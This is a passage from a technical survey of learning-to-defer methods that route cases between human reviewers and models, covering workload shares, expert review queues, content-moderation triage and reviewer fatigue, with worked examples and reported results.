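The methods described so far estimate each reviewer's skill from past decisions. A firm with a new team has no such records, and old records can be unreliable if the cases have changed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes a system that starts with no knowledge of the agents' skills and learns from the cases it assigns. Cases arrive one at a time, and each goes to exactly one agent, either a person or a model. Each agent j has a fixed target share αⱼ of the work, and the shares add up to 1. For example, a hospital might want a model to read 90% of its scans and a radiologist 10%.

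This is a bandit problem, a series of choices in which each choice reveals only its own result. If Ana decides a case, the result shows whether she was right, but not whether Ben would have been. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* mentions a 2024 method that took a similar approach to deferring to a single expert on a limited budget. Wu and colleagues handle several agents, each with its own long-run workload share.

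### The best policy when skills are known

Let μⱼ(x) be the probability that agent j is right on a case with features x. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy sends each case to the agent with the highest

μⱼ(x) − vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the agent's shadow price. DeCCaF's assignment program has the same form, but its prices apply to one batch. Here they stay the same for every case, at levels that give each agent the right share on average.

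With two agents, the policy is easy to derive. Let Δ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₂(x) be the first agent's lead on a case, and let α be the first agent's share. If the second agent decided everything, the system's accuracy would be that agent's average, M₂. Giving a share α of the cases to the first agent changes this to

M₂ + αD₁,

where D₁ is the first agent's average lead on the cases it receives. M₂ and α are fixed, so the best policy makes D₁ as large as possible by giving the first agent the cases where its lead is largest. The cut-off is the lead at which the first agent's share runs out, and it equals v₁ − v₂.

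### When context beats random assignment

Random assignment at the same shares has an accuracy of M₂ + αD, where D is the first agent's average lead over all cases. If D₂ is the first agent's average lead on the cases that go to the second agent, then D = αD₁ + (1 − α)D₂. The gain from using the features is therefore

α(D₁ − D) = α(1 − α)(D₁ − D₂).

Suppose Ana and Ben review three kinds of payment:

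| Payments | Share of all cases | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Ana's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30% | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Ordinary | 50% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Foreign | 20% | 70% | 80% | −10 points |

If Ana's share is 40%, she should take all the large payments and some ordinary ones. Her average lead over Ben is 15 points on her own cases and −3.3 points on his, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.6 × (15 + 3.3), or 4.4 points, which raises accuracy from 82.6% to 87%.

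If she can take only 10% of the cases, all of them should be large payments. The gain falls to 1.6 points, but each case she decides now contributes more. The shorter formula in the paper's main text would give 5.6 points here, but it applies only when both agents can take every case on which they are better, which is rarely true when reviewers are scarce.

Context can help even when one agent is better on every case. If Ana leads Ben by 20 points on half the cases and by 2 on the rest, and each must take half, giving Ana the first group gains 4.5 points on average over splitting the cases at random. Context helps only because her lead varies, so Wu and colleagues' claim that it helps whenever the agents' performance depends on it is slightly too strong. If Ana and Ben are both 10 points worse on foreign payments, knowing that a payment is foreign doesn't help to choose between them.

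### A queue in which nothing waits

At the start, the system knows neither the skills nor the prices. For each agent, it fits a model that predicts from the features whether the agent will be right, using either logistic regression or a set of 20 small decision trees. It enforces the shares with a virtual queue for each agent, a running count of how far the agent is above its share. For each new case, the algorithm

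- estimates every agent's probability of being right;
- subtracts η times the length of that agent's queue, Qⱼ;
- gives the case to the agent with the highest result;
- observes whether that agent was right and updates its accuracy model;
- updates every queue.

The update for each queue is

new Qⱼ = max(0, Qⱼ + 1 − αⱼ) if agent j got the case, and max(0, Qⱼ − αⱼ) otherwise.

If Ana's share is 20% and her queue is empty, assigning her one case raises the queue to 0.8. Each case that goes to someone else then lowers it by 0.2, so the queue is empty again after four such cases. The penalty ηQⱼ acts as a shadow price that the system keeps adjusting.

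A system that always acts on its current estimates may stop assigning cases to an agent after a few unlucky decisions. Thompson sampling, a standard remedy, draws a plausible accuracy for each agent at random, from a wider range when there is less evidence. In the experiments, it did about as well as using the estimates directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the workload shares already force the system to keep trying every agent. This guarantees some evidence about each agent, but not on every kind of case.

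### How strong the penalty should be

The experiments mostly used η = 0.5, which makes the penalty strong. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal shares and Ana gets the first case. Her queue is then 0.5 and her penalty 0.25, so she gets the second case only if her estimated lead over Ben is more than 25 points. If it goes to Ben instead, Ana's queue drops to zero, Ben's rises to 0.5, and he needs a lead of more than 25 points to get the third case. If the estimated gap never exceeds 25 points, the two alternate regardless of the cases' features.

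Occasional larger gaps leave both queues at 0.5, and the system can then choose either agent for the next case. The agent who gets it ends up with a penalty 0.5 higher than the other's, so the following case must go to the other agent unless a gap exceeds 50 points. The system then assigns only every second case on skill and achieves roughly half of the possible gain.

Results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that may contain tumours, fit this pattern. With equal shares, random assignment had an error rate of about 31% and the online methods about 23%. A benchmark without workload limits had an error rate of 16%, but it happened to split the cases about equally, so the lack of limits alone doesn't explain its lower error. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between 23% and 16% to learning online, but the penalty probably accounts for much of it, since smaller values of η reduced the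 error on these images. The 16% is also an optimistic estimate, because the benchmark learned the agents' skills from the same images used to score it.

The theory shows the same trade-off. Regret here is the number of correct decisions lost compared with the best policy that keeps to the same shares when the agents' skills are known. Over T cases, it is at most ηT, the loss from the penalty, plus the regret from learning. With η at 0.5, the first term alone allows one lost decision for every two cases, so the bound is too loose to be useful. For two agents and 10,000 cases, the theory suggests an η of about 0.014, which limits the loss from the penalty to at most 141 correct decisions. The bound on the regret from learning applies to an exact form of Thompson sampling, not to the approximations used in the experiments.

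A smaller η lets workloads drift further from their targets. With A agents, no agent can be more than A(1 + 1/η) + 2 cases above its target, however poor the accuracy estimates are. For two agents, this limit is 8 cases at η = 0.5 and about 145 at η = 0.014.

With η = 0.5, the queues kept workloads very close to the targets. On bank marketing data with target shares of 20% and 80%, the actual shares typically came within one percentage point of the targets after 96 to 158 cases, depending on the method, and then stayed there. In a simulation with known skills, the difference between the two penalties averaged 0.471, close to the correct difference in shadow prices of 0.481. But each case given to the first agent raised the difference between the penalties by at least 0.35, so it fluctuated widely from case to case.

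### Why a share is weaker than a daily limit

The virtual queue controls workloads more tightly than the fixed threshold of Charusaie and Samadi, because it corrects for past excesses. With one reviewer, one model and η at 0.5, the limit of 8 excess cases applies to any stretch of the stream, including a single day. In the previous section's example of 4,000 cases a day and 200 review slots, a target of 4.8%, or 192 cases, would therefore ensure that the reviewer gets at most 200 cases a day.

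That guarantee depends on exactly 4,000 cases arriving, because a share grows with the number of cases while a reviewer's hours are fixed. If 6,000 cases arrive on a busy Monday, a 4.8% share means 288 reviews, and the queue doesn't register this as an overload. DeCCaF's capacity matrix would still limit the reviewer to 200.

Absences cause a different problem, because the algorithm later compensates for the cases a reviewer missed. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal shares, and a firm removes Ana from the choices while she is away for 100 cases. Ben gets all of them, and his queue grows to about 50. When Ana returns, the algorithm sends her roughly the next 50 cases in a row, whatever they are, until the queues are level. To prevent this, the firm would have to change the shares during her absence or reset the queues afterwards.

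Because the shares add up to 1 and someone must decide every case, each agent has to take its full share. Wu and colleagues tested one extension with an additional model that had no workload limit. The extension made fewer errors than that model alone, and fewer than random assignment between the two limited agents. But the limited agents' shares added up to 100%, so they could have decided every case between them. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when most cases have to stay with the model.

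### One person and an image classifier

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used real human decisions from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. Each person classified 200 images, with four levels of distortion.

Wu and colleagues paired the answers of one participant, labelled Human 48, with those of VGG-19, an image-recognition network retrained for the task. One of the two was right on 77% of the images and the other on 86%. The assignment system could use only each image's level of distortion. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that, in these data, people did better than the machines at the lowest level of distortion and most of the machines did better than people at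 the highest, so this feature is a sensible choice.

The first agent's share of the images was 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80%. Across these shares and four versions of the algorithm, the error rate was 1.26 to 4.21 percentage points lower than with random assignment at the same shares. With equal shares and random assignment, the two agents would be wrong on 18.5% of the images. Even if the largest reduction occurred at equal shares, their error rate would still be 14.3%, no better than that of the more accurate agent working alone.

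These gains are less certain than they look, because the standard error that Wu and colleagues report, at most 0.09 points, reflects only the order in which the images arrived. They made a stream of 2,000 cases by repeating each of 200 images ten times, so the system learned from some copies of an image and was scored on others, with the same human answer each time. With only about 50 different images at each level of distortion, the measured gap between the person and the network at any one level could be off by about 7 points by chance. A system that fully exploited these chance differences would appear to gain roughly 2 points at equal shares, even if distortion had no effect on who was better.

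*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* also uses human labels of small photographs, but sets no workload shares. Its researchers grouped the labels into three simulated experts and added errors that reduced each expert's accuracy to about 44%. The online system was 65.2% accurate, compared with 61.5% for a rule that deferred when the classifier was less than 50% confident and picked an expert at random. But the online system sent about 95% of the images to the experts, while the simpler rule sent about 55%. A penalty for each consultation did little to limit the workload.

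### Agents that face unfamiliar data

The other experiments paired models with each other. The table gives the reduction in error compared with random assignment at the same shares, again as a range over five shares and four versions of the algorithm.

| Data | Agents | Cases | Accuracy of each agent | Reduction in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 tissue images | Two classifiers from different hospitals | 2,000 | 69%, 69% | 4.25–8.03 |
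| MMLU exam questions | Two language models | 217 | 32%, 47% | 2.47–6.15 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Two language models | 5,880 | 58%, 56% | 4.07–6.65 |
| Bank marketing | Two models with different features | 12,357 | 91%, 53% | 4.80–10.70 |
| Coupon offers | Two models with different features | 3,624 | 72%, 57% | 0.60–1.80 |

The largest gain was on the bank data, where the system reduced the error rate from about 28% to 17% at equal shares. The better model alone would have been wrong on only 9% of the cases, but the quota sent half of them to a model that was barely better than chance.

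On the same bank data, Wu and colleagues tried 25 other ways of dividing the features between the two models, and the system beat random assignment every time. Its gains were larger when there were more cases on which one agent was clearly better, as the gain formula predicts.

The Camelyon17 test is the clearest example of what Wu and colleagues call distribution shift. They trained two classifiers, each on images from a different hospital, and tested both on images from a third. Each classifier's accuracy at its own hospital would therefore have been a poor guide to its accuracy at the third, so the system had to learn the classifiers' strengths from the new images.

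But nothing changed once the stream had begun, because the cases came in random order from a fixed set. The experiment therefore shows that the system can learn after a shift, but doesn't test whether it can track one that happens during the stream. The system's decision trees give every past result equal weight, so if Ana improved halfway through the year, the estimates would lag behind for months.

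*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* tests changing skills. Over a stream of 100,000 news stories, three simulated experts each gradually lost skill on some topics and gained it on others, and they became available or unavailable at random. The system kept choosing experts who were usually right on the stories it sent them. No published test combines changing skills with workload shares for each reviewer.

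### When the true label is late or missing

The algorithm needs to know whether the chosen agent was right before it assigns the next case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, make a similar assumption, which suits their weather-forecasting example because tomorrow's temperature becomes known whichever forecast the system used. They point out that once the outcome is known, the system can score its own model on every case, even when it consulted an expert. Wu and colleagues update only their estimate of the agent that decided. If people decide 80% of the cases and the model can be run on all of them, scoring it every time would provide five times as much evidence about its accuracy.

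Fraud labels can take weeks to arrive. With 1,000 cases a day and a 30-day delay, the system would assign 30,000 cases before it learned anything about its agents. The longest stream in the experiments had only 21,000 cases. The virtual queues would still enforce the workload shares, because they depend only on assignment counts, but the choice of agent would be little better than random for the first month.

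An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of the effect of delayed labels. They assigned the bank data in batches and revealed the labels only after each batch was complete. Batches of 100 did slightly better than assigning cases one at a time, because the system could compare all the cases in a batch and give each agent an exact number of them. Very large batches did worse, because the system learned too late. The experiment doesn't isolate the harm from late labels, because batching also delays the assignments, which lets the system benefit from making them jointly.

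Wu and colleagues note that standard bandit methods can accommodate delayed results. Missing results are harder to handle. As noted earlier, when a bank has labels only for accepted applicants, a harsh reviewer can look more accurate than a better colleague. A system that learns online would act on this error and send the harsh reviewer more of the cases on which that reviewer seems most accurate. The workload shares would limit how many cases the reviewer gets, but not which ones. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies online learning in a setting where the label comes from the review itself and cases wait in real queues.

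## Deferral when cases wait in a queue for review

In the methods described so far, a reviewer decides a case as soon as the system assigns it. The virtual queues in the previous section only count assignments, and no cases wait in them. But reviews take time, so a case deferred at a busy moment has to wait behind others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, an October 2026 paper by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, includes that wait in the cost of deferral.

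In this setting, a language model answers a stream of queries, at most one per time step. The system receives a confidence level for each answer, then either releases the answer or sends the query to a team of experts who share one queue. Review speed and a maximum queue length limit the experts' capacity, rather than quotas.

### The cost of each step

In each step, the system pays

- c_wait for every query in the queue;
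- c_review if it sends a new query to the experts;
- c_error if it releases a wrong answer.

When the stream ends, it also pays for the waiting time until the queue is empty. Suppose the experts complete one review per step with probability ρ. With b queries in the queue, the next review takes 1/ρ steps on average, and all b queries wait during that time. Adding up the cost as the queue shrinks from b to 0 gives the expected cost of clearing it:

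D(b) = c_wait × b(b + 1)/(2ρ).

If c_wait is 0.01 and ρ is 0.5, clearing nine queries costs 0.9 and clearing ten costs 1.1. The tenth query adds 0.2 because ten reviews take 20 steps on average and each step of waiting costs 0.01. The first query adds only 0.02.

### When a query should join the queue

Let h be the probability that the model is right at a given confidence level. Releasing an answer at that level has an expected cost of c_error(1 − h). Deferring the query instead costs c_review and makes the queue one query longer than it would otherwise have been. The queries already waiting cost the same in this step either way, so they drop out of the comparison. The marginal cost of deferral is then

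M(b) = c_review + (expected future cost with the extra query − expected future cost without it).

The best policy defers when c_error(1 − h) > M(b), or equivalently when

h < 1 − M(b)/c_error.

Saketos and colleagues prove that M(b) never falls as the queue grows, so the accuracy threshold on the right never rises. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also derives threshold policies for congested experts, using a continuous-time model.

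With the waiting cost and service chance from the example above, a cost of 1 for a wrong answer and a cost of 0.25 for a review, M in the last step of the stream is 0.26 if the queue is empty and 0.44 if nine queries are waiting. (The tenth query adds 0.19 here, not 0.2, because it starts to incur waiting costs only in the next step.) The threshold falls from 74% to 56%. The system would therefore send an answer with a 65% chance of being right to an expert if the queue was empty, but release it if nine queries were waiting.

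Earlier in the stream, the extra query adds at least as much cost, because later queries may have to wait behind it or go unreviewed. M(b) acts as a deferral cost that the system recalculates at every step, and it rises when experts are slower. In one simulation, the model alone got 68% of queries right. The combined system got 77% right when the experts completed a review in one step out of five, and 99% when they completed one in every step. The average queue was shorter than one query throughout.

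### Learning only from completed reviews

The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from expert reviews. This feedback is selective because nobody checks the answers that the system releases. It is also delayed because a label arrives only after the deferred query has waited in the queue and an expert has reviewed it. Each label uses review time and can make other queries wait.

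A system that acts on the average of past results can fail permanently under these conditions. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, but the first three answers that experts review happen to be right. The system then estimates an accuracy of 100% and releases every later answer at that level without review, so it gets no more labels there and never corrects the estimate.

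The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a low estimate of the model's accuracy. If experts have reviewed n answers at a level and a share ĥ were right, the algorithm uses the smallest accuracy q that satisfies

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the number of steps and kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities ĥ and q. Before any reviews, the estimate is zero, so the algorithm treats every answer at that level as wrong. With T at 100,000, three right answers out of three raise the estimate to only about 1%. With the costs used in the main experiments, the threshold is never above 69%, and a level whose answers are always right passes it after at most 39 reviews.

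The algorithm also uses the low estimates to calculate M(b). If the model seems unreliable, future queries will need more reviews, which makes a place in the queue more valuable now. The algorithm therefore collects fewer labels when the experts are busy.

### How fast the regret grows

Regret here is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the model's accuracy at every level and faces the same queue. Let K be the number of confidence levels. If each level's accuracy is at least γ away from every threshold that the best policy uses (apart from exact ties, where either choice costs the same), KL-PBD's regret is of order

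K log T/γ.

Without that condition, regret is at most of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per query shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

The square root comes from levels that are close to the threshold but not too close. If a level's accuracy differs from the threshold by δ, it takes roughly 1/δ² reviews to determine which side it is on. Each wrong choice in the meantime adds about δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/δ. If δ is very small, there are never enough reviews to determine the side, but each mistake adds almost no regret. In a simulation with ten levels, 200,000 queries and immediate reviews, regret was 250 at a δ of 0.0025, peaked at about 1,600 near 0.019 and fell to 439 at 0.08.

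The worst-case bound is a very loose guide to actual regret. With the settings of the main experiments, its full formula gives a limit of about 23,000, while KL-PBD's highest average regret was 452.

### Tests on maths and medical questions

The experiments use three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (school maths), NuminaMath (competition maths) and MedMCQA (medical exams). Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times. The system took the most common answer and set the confidence level by how many answers matched it.

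In each run, 100,000 questions arrived, one per step. The experts completed a review in 35% of steps on average, and the queue held at most eight questions. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step of waiting. The experts were simulated, and their answers came from the datasets' answer keys.

The table gives the average regret over 100 runs, in units of one wrong answer. KL-PBD+ is a variant of KL-PBD that raises its accuracy estimates faster, but the proofs cover only KL-PBD. The greedy version uses past averages. The naive version assumes that the share of matching answers equals the probability of being right. The last column gives the regret of the better of two algorithms that learn the accuracies but ignore the queue unless it is full.

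| Questions | Model | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy | Naive | Ignores queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 71 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,228 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-4B | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 4,985 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-0.6B | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 21,540 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-4B | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

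Learning mattered most on the medical questions, where agreement between the model's answers was a poor guide to whether they were right. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. Agreement was a much better guide on the maths questions. The naive version had lower regret than KL-PBD in two of the four maths rows and in another maths test with a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In that test, its regret was also slightly lower than that of KL-PBD+ (102 against 115). A firm whose confidence scores are already well calibrated may therefore gain little from KL-PBD for a long time.

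The greedy version failed in the way described above. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs, and the runs with fewer deferrals had much higher regret.

### What ignoring the queue costs

In a separate test, Saketos and colleagues varied the experts' speed, using Qwen3-4B on 50,000 medical questions. The table shows the regret for each probability that an expert completes a review in a given step.

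| Algorithm | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+ | 36 | 39 | 31 | 30 | 42 |
| Same learning rule, ignoring the queue | 8,605 | 3,074 | 585 | 285 | 42 |

When the experts review every question before the next one arrives, the two algorithms behave identically. With the slowest experts, ignoring the queue adds a loss equivalent to about 8,600 wrong answers, or one for every six questions.

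This comparison puts the second algorithm at a disadvantage because it ignores the cost of waiting. A sensible firm that couldn't monitor its queue would at least add the average cost of waiting to the review fee, but none of the baselines combines such a fee with learning.

Two simpler baselines come closer to isolating the effect of using queue length to decide when to defer. One releases all answers above a fixed confidence level. The other sets a maximum queue length for each confidence level and defers only when the queue is shorter than that. Saketos and colleagues tuned both in advance, assuming that the confidence scores were calibrated and all levels were equally common. In all nine tests, the fixed cut-off had higher regret, at 1.2 to 17 times that of the queue-based rule. Part of that gap may come from the tuning, because a fixed cut-off cannot adjust if low-confidence answers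 are more common than expected.

### Learning to moderate posts

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), the first version of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, studies a harder problem because the system also has to learn which answer to give when nobody reviews a case. Its example is a social network. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every four million monthly posts.

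The system decides whether to keep or remove each new post, whether to send it for review, and which post the reviewers see next. Each post belongs to a known type and stays relevant for a limited time, called its lifetime. A harmful post does damage in every period it stays up, and wrongly removing a harmless post causes a loss in every period it stays down. A reviewer always determines correctly whether a post is harmful and reverses a wrong decision, but the reversal helps only for the rest of the post's lifetime.

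When the system knows how harmful each type tends to be, it uses an algorithm called BACID. Let K now be the number of types and L the longest lifetime. BACID sends a post for review if

(expected loss over its lifetime without review)/√(KL) ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

The longer the queue, the greater the expected benefit BACID requires before it sends a post to review. The algorithm doesn't require forecasts of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be working, because a shortage of reviewers lengthens the queue. BACID chooses the next post to review from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

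One of the paper's simulations has two types of post. Text posts last 10,000 periods, and half are harmful. Videos last 1,000 periods, and 95% are harmful. Without review, the best decision on a text has an expected loss of 5,000, and the best decision on a video (removing it) has an expected loss of 50. Dividing these losses by √(2 × 10,000), or about 141, gives queue limits of 35 for texts and 0.35 for videos. BACID therefore accepts another text for review only if no more than 35 texts are waiting, and another video only if no videos are waiting.

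These limits make sense if the system knows that most videos are harmful. Lykouris and Weng simulated a system that doesn't know this and uses a high estimate of the loss for types with few reviews, a standard way to encourage exploration. It sent some videos for review, but more texts were always waiting, so the reviewers never reached the videos. With no labels for any of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived, the system kept them all up.

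OLBACID addresses this problem by adding a second queue that holds one post. If it's still unclear whether a type of post is mostly harmful, the system can put a post of that type in this queue, which reviewers check first. In the simulation, this was enough for the system to learn early that it should remove videos. KL-PBD doesn't need a priority queue because the language model's answers are fixed, labels affect only whether to defer, and experts eventually review every deferred query.

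### Comparing the two guarantees

Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's average regret per period is at most of order √(KL). Using only the machine or sending every post to reviewers can lead to regret of order L. For example, if one post arrives per period and reviewers can handle one every two periods, sending them everything makes the queue keep growing, and most posts expire before anyone looks at them. Learning adds a term of order KL/√T, which shrinks as the number of periods T grows, plus smaller terms.

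The remaining √(KL) term does not vanish over time, whereas KL-PBD's average regret does. This difference doesn't show that KL-PBD is the better algorithm, because the papers measure regret against different policies. Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealised plan in which reviewers see every admitted post immediately, which no real queue can match. They also allow arrivals and staffing to change over time, while Saketos and colleagues assume both follow fixed patterns.

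The evidence for BACID comes from simulations with two types of post. In one simulation, the reviewers could handle three quarters of the posts for 4,000 periods and then only a sixth for 1,000 periods, in a repeating cycle. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for post lifetimes of up to 500 periods. Regret was much higher for a rival policy that was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period and adjusted admissions for them, but not for the state of the queue. Such a policy is set to use all of the reviewers' time, which leaves no slack to clear the backlog after a chance surge. This comparison is better evidence for taking the queue into account than a comparison with a system that assigns no penalty to waiting.

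### When experts make mistakes

Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, and Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open question. If an expert is right with probability e, a review lowers the expected cost of errors by c_error(e − h), not c_error(1 − h). The best rule is then to defer when

h < e − M(b)/c_error.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and deferring a query costs M(b) = 0.30, which includes the effect of a longer queue on later queries. With perfect experts, the threshold is 70%, so the system defers an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. If the experts are right only 85% of the time, the threshold should be 55%, and the system should not defer that answer because doing so would save only 0.25 in expected error cost.

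Adding experts' expected errors to the review fee would correct the rule if experts were equally accurate on every query. But queries that are hard for a language model may also be hard for people, and then the queue fills with cases where review helps less than the rule implies.

Expert errors also corrupt the labels. If the model is right 60% of the time, the experts are right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 51% of queries. If they also rarely give the same wrong answer, the system will estimate the model's accuracy at about 51%, and more reviews won't correct this. It will then defer too much because it underestimates the model's accuracy and overestimates the experts'. The bias could go the other way if experts see the model's answer first and tend to accept it.

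Montreuil and colleagues, in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, allow for wrong expert answers. The system pays a fee to consult an expert and may correct the answer. However, the fee doesn't depend on a queue, and the system always learns the true outcome. Neither paper on queues lets the experts' accuracy depend on their workload.

### When the cost of waiting is uncertain

KL-PBD also requires all three costs as inputs. A firm can usually calculate what a review costs, but the cost of keeping a customer waiting is harder to measure. Reviews show whether the model was right but don't measure the harm done by delay, so the algorithm can't correct a wrong waiting cost as it learns.

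Saketos and colleagues ran KL-PBD with different waiting costs in a simulation where a wrong answer had a cost of 2, a review had a cost of 0.25, and experts completed a review in half of the steps. Each run used the correct waiting cost, but the results can also be used to estimate the effect of using the wrong one.

| Waiting cost | Average queue | Deferral rate | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
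| 0.01 | 2.11 | 48.7% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 43.5% | 88.6% |

If the true waiting cost is 0.1 but the firm enters 0.01, it gets the queue in the first row and a total cost of about 0.51 per step. The correct setting would give 0.41, so the mistake raises the total by about 25%. Over 50,000 steps, the extra cost is roughly 5,100, more than 40 times the regret from having to learn the model's accuracy. Entering 0.1 when the true cost is 0.01 raises the total by only about 6%. A firm that is unsure of its waiting cost should therefore err on the high side, at least in a setting like this one.

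The harm from waiting may also grow unevenly. Under the 30-minute Brazilian limit, a bank loses little if a review takes 20 minutes, but a review that takes 40 comes too late. KL-PBD adds the same penalty for every step of waiting and assumes that a late review is still useful. Lykouris and Weng's model is closer to the bank's situation because a review has no value after a post's lifetime ends, but each period of delay before then still does the same amount of harm.

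## Deferral when reviewers tire

A heavy workload can make reviews less accurate as well as slower. The methods described so far assume that a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases they have already handled that day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* drops this assumption and presents FALCON, a deferral system for a single reviewer whose accuracy changes with each case they take, and FA-L2D, a benchmark of simulated reviewers who tire at different rates.

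### A curve for warming up and tiring

Let a(n) be the probability that the reviewer is right on the nth case they review in a session. Accuracy first rises from a starting level a₀ to a peak at case n₁:

a(n) = a₀ + (a_peak − a₀)(n/n₁)².

After that it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

a(n) = a_floor + (a_peak − a_floor) / (1 + exp(k(n − n₂))).

The decline is halfway complete at case n₂, and k sets how steep it is. In one of the three published examples, the reviewer starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%, with k at 0.09. The peak comes at 2.5% of the session's length and the halfway point at 50%. In a session of 200 cases, n₁ is therefore 5 and n₂ is 100, which gives these accuracies:

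| Case reviewed | 1st | 5th | 50th | 80th | 100th | 120th | 150th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 88.6% | 72.5% | 56.4% | 50.5% |

The classifier in the main test is right on 65% of images. This reviewer is more accurate than the classifier for about the first 108 cases and less accurate afterwards.

### Why each deferral affects later ones

When a reviewer's accuracy is fixed and their time unlimited, a system can consider each case separately. Here it has to plan ahead, so the researchers treat deferral as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so it consists of the current image and the number of cases reviewed so far. That number rises by one only when the system defers a case rather than leaving it to the model.

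Suppose the example reviewer will take 120 cases in a session. Inserting an extra case as their 50th moves every later review one place further along the curve, so the expected number of correct reviews rises only by a(121), or 0.56. If the model is 80% likely to be right on the extra case, deferring it loses 0.24 expected correct decisions, even though the reviewer is 94.5% likely to be right on their 50th case.

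### Penalties that keep deferral within a band

FALCON learns by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. It receives one point for each correct final decision and becomes more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than expected. Later points count for 1% less per case, so an error 100 cases later has only 37% of the weight of an immediate one. FALCON therefore underestimates the harm that an early deferral does late in the session.

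The firm sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases deferred. To get about 40% coverage, the researchers set the limits at 0.55 and 0.65. If J is the average share deferred, training subtracts

u × max(0, J − 0.65) + l × max(0, 0.55 − J)

from the expected reward. The weights u and l change as training proceeds. If the system defers 75% of cases, u rises after each round of simulated sessions until deferring less becomes worthwhile. If it defers 45%, l rises instead. Inside the band, both weights fall back towards zero.

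J is an average over sessions, so the band doesn't limit the share in any single session. A reviewer who gets 160 of 200 cases in one session and 80 in the next has an average share of 60%, in the middle of the band, but would be exhausted by the end of the first session. DeCCaF's capacity matrix would rule out such a session. FALCON's share can also shift after training, because it samples from its probabilities in training but always takes the more probable option in the tests.

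### Tests on four sets of images

The benchmark uses CIFAR-100, Chaoyang and MiceBone from earlier sections, and Flickr10K, a set of 10,700 photographs labelled with eight emotions. Sessions have 200 images for CIFAR-100 and 100 for the others. All the reviewers are simulated, and the benchmark uses the human labels in Chaoyang and MiceBone only to determine the correct answers. Each session draws a new curve at random. On CIFAR-100, the peak is between 80% and 100% and the floor between 40% and 50%.

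The four rival methods all treat the reviewer's accuracy as constant. Two of them are Mozannar and Sontag's one-stage method and Madras and colleagues' two-stage method. The other two, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, adapt to new reviewers from a few examples of their answers. FALCON outperformed all four at every level of coverage on all four datasets. The table gives the area under the coverage-accuracy curve.

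| Method | CIFAR-100 | Chaoyang | Flickr10K | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 70.87 | 83.24 | 63.06 | 84.61 |
| Two-stage | 70.50 | 83.15 | 61.77 | 84.58 |
| L2D-Pop | 71.01 | 82.65 | 62.72 | 83.96 |
| EA-L2D | 66.26 | 82.39 | 63.26 | 84.59 |
| FALCON | 74.01 | 84.13 | 64.40 | 86.08 |

The researchers also tested three reviewers on CIFAR-100. One stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, one tired at a normal rate, and one fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. The researchers trained some systems on the tested reviewer's own curve and others only on the random curves.

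| Reviewer | FALCON, own curve | Best rival, own curve | FALCON, new reviewer | Best rival, new reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 79.58 | 78.78 | 79.70 | 77.25 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.93 | 73.10 | 76.20 | 71.56 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.36 | 67.36 | 71.68 | 67.49 |

FALCON lost at most 0.7 points with reviewers it had not been trained on. The steady reviewer was a real test of transfer, because none of the random curves had a floor above 50%.

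For the two tiring reviewers, splitting the cases between the person and the model was more accurate than giving them all to either one. The curve makes this almost certain, even if the cases are split at random. The example reviewer would average about 72% accuracy on all 200 cases, but 91% on a random 100. With the model at 65% on the rest, the system would reach 78%.

### Fatigue changes how many cases to defer, not which

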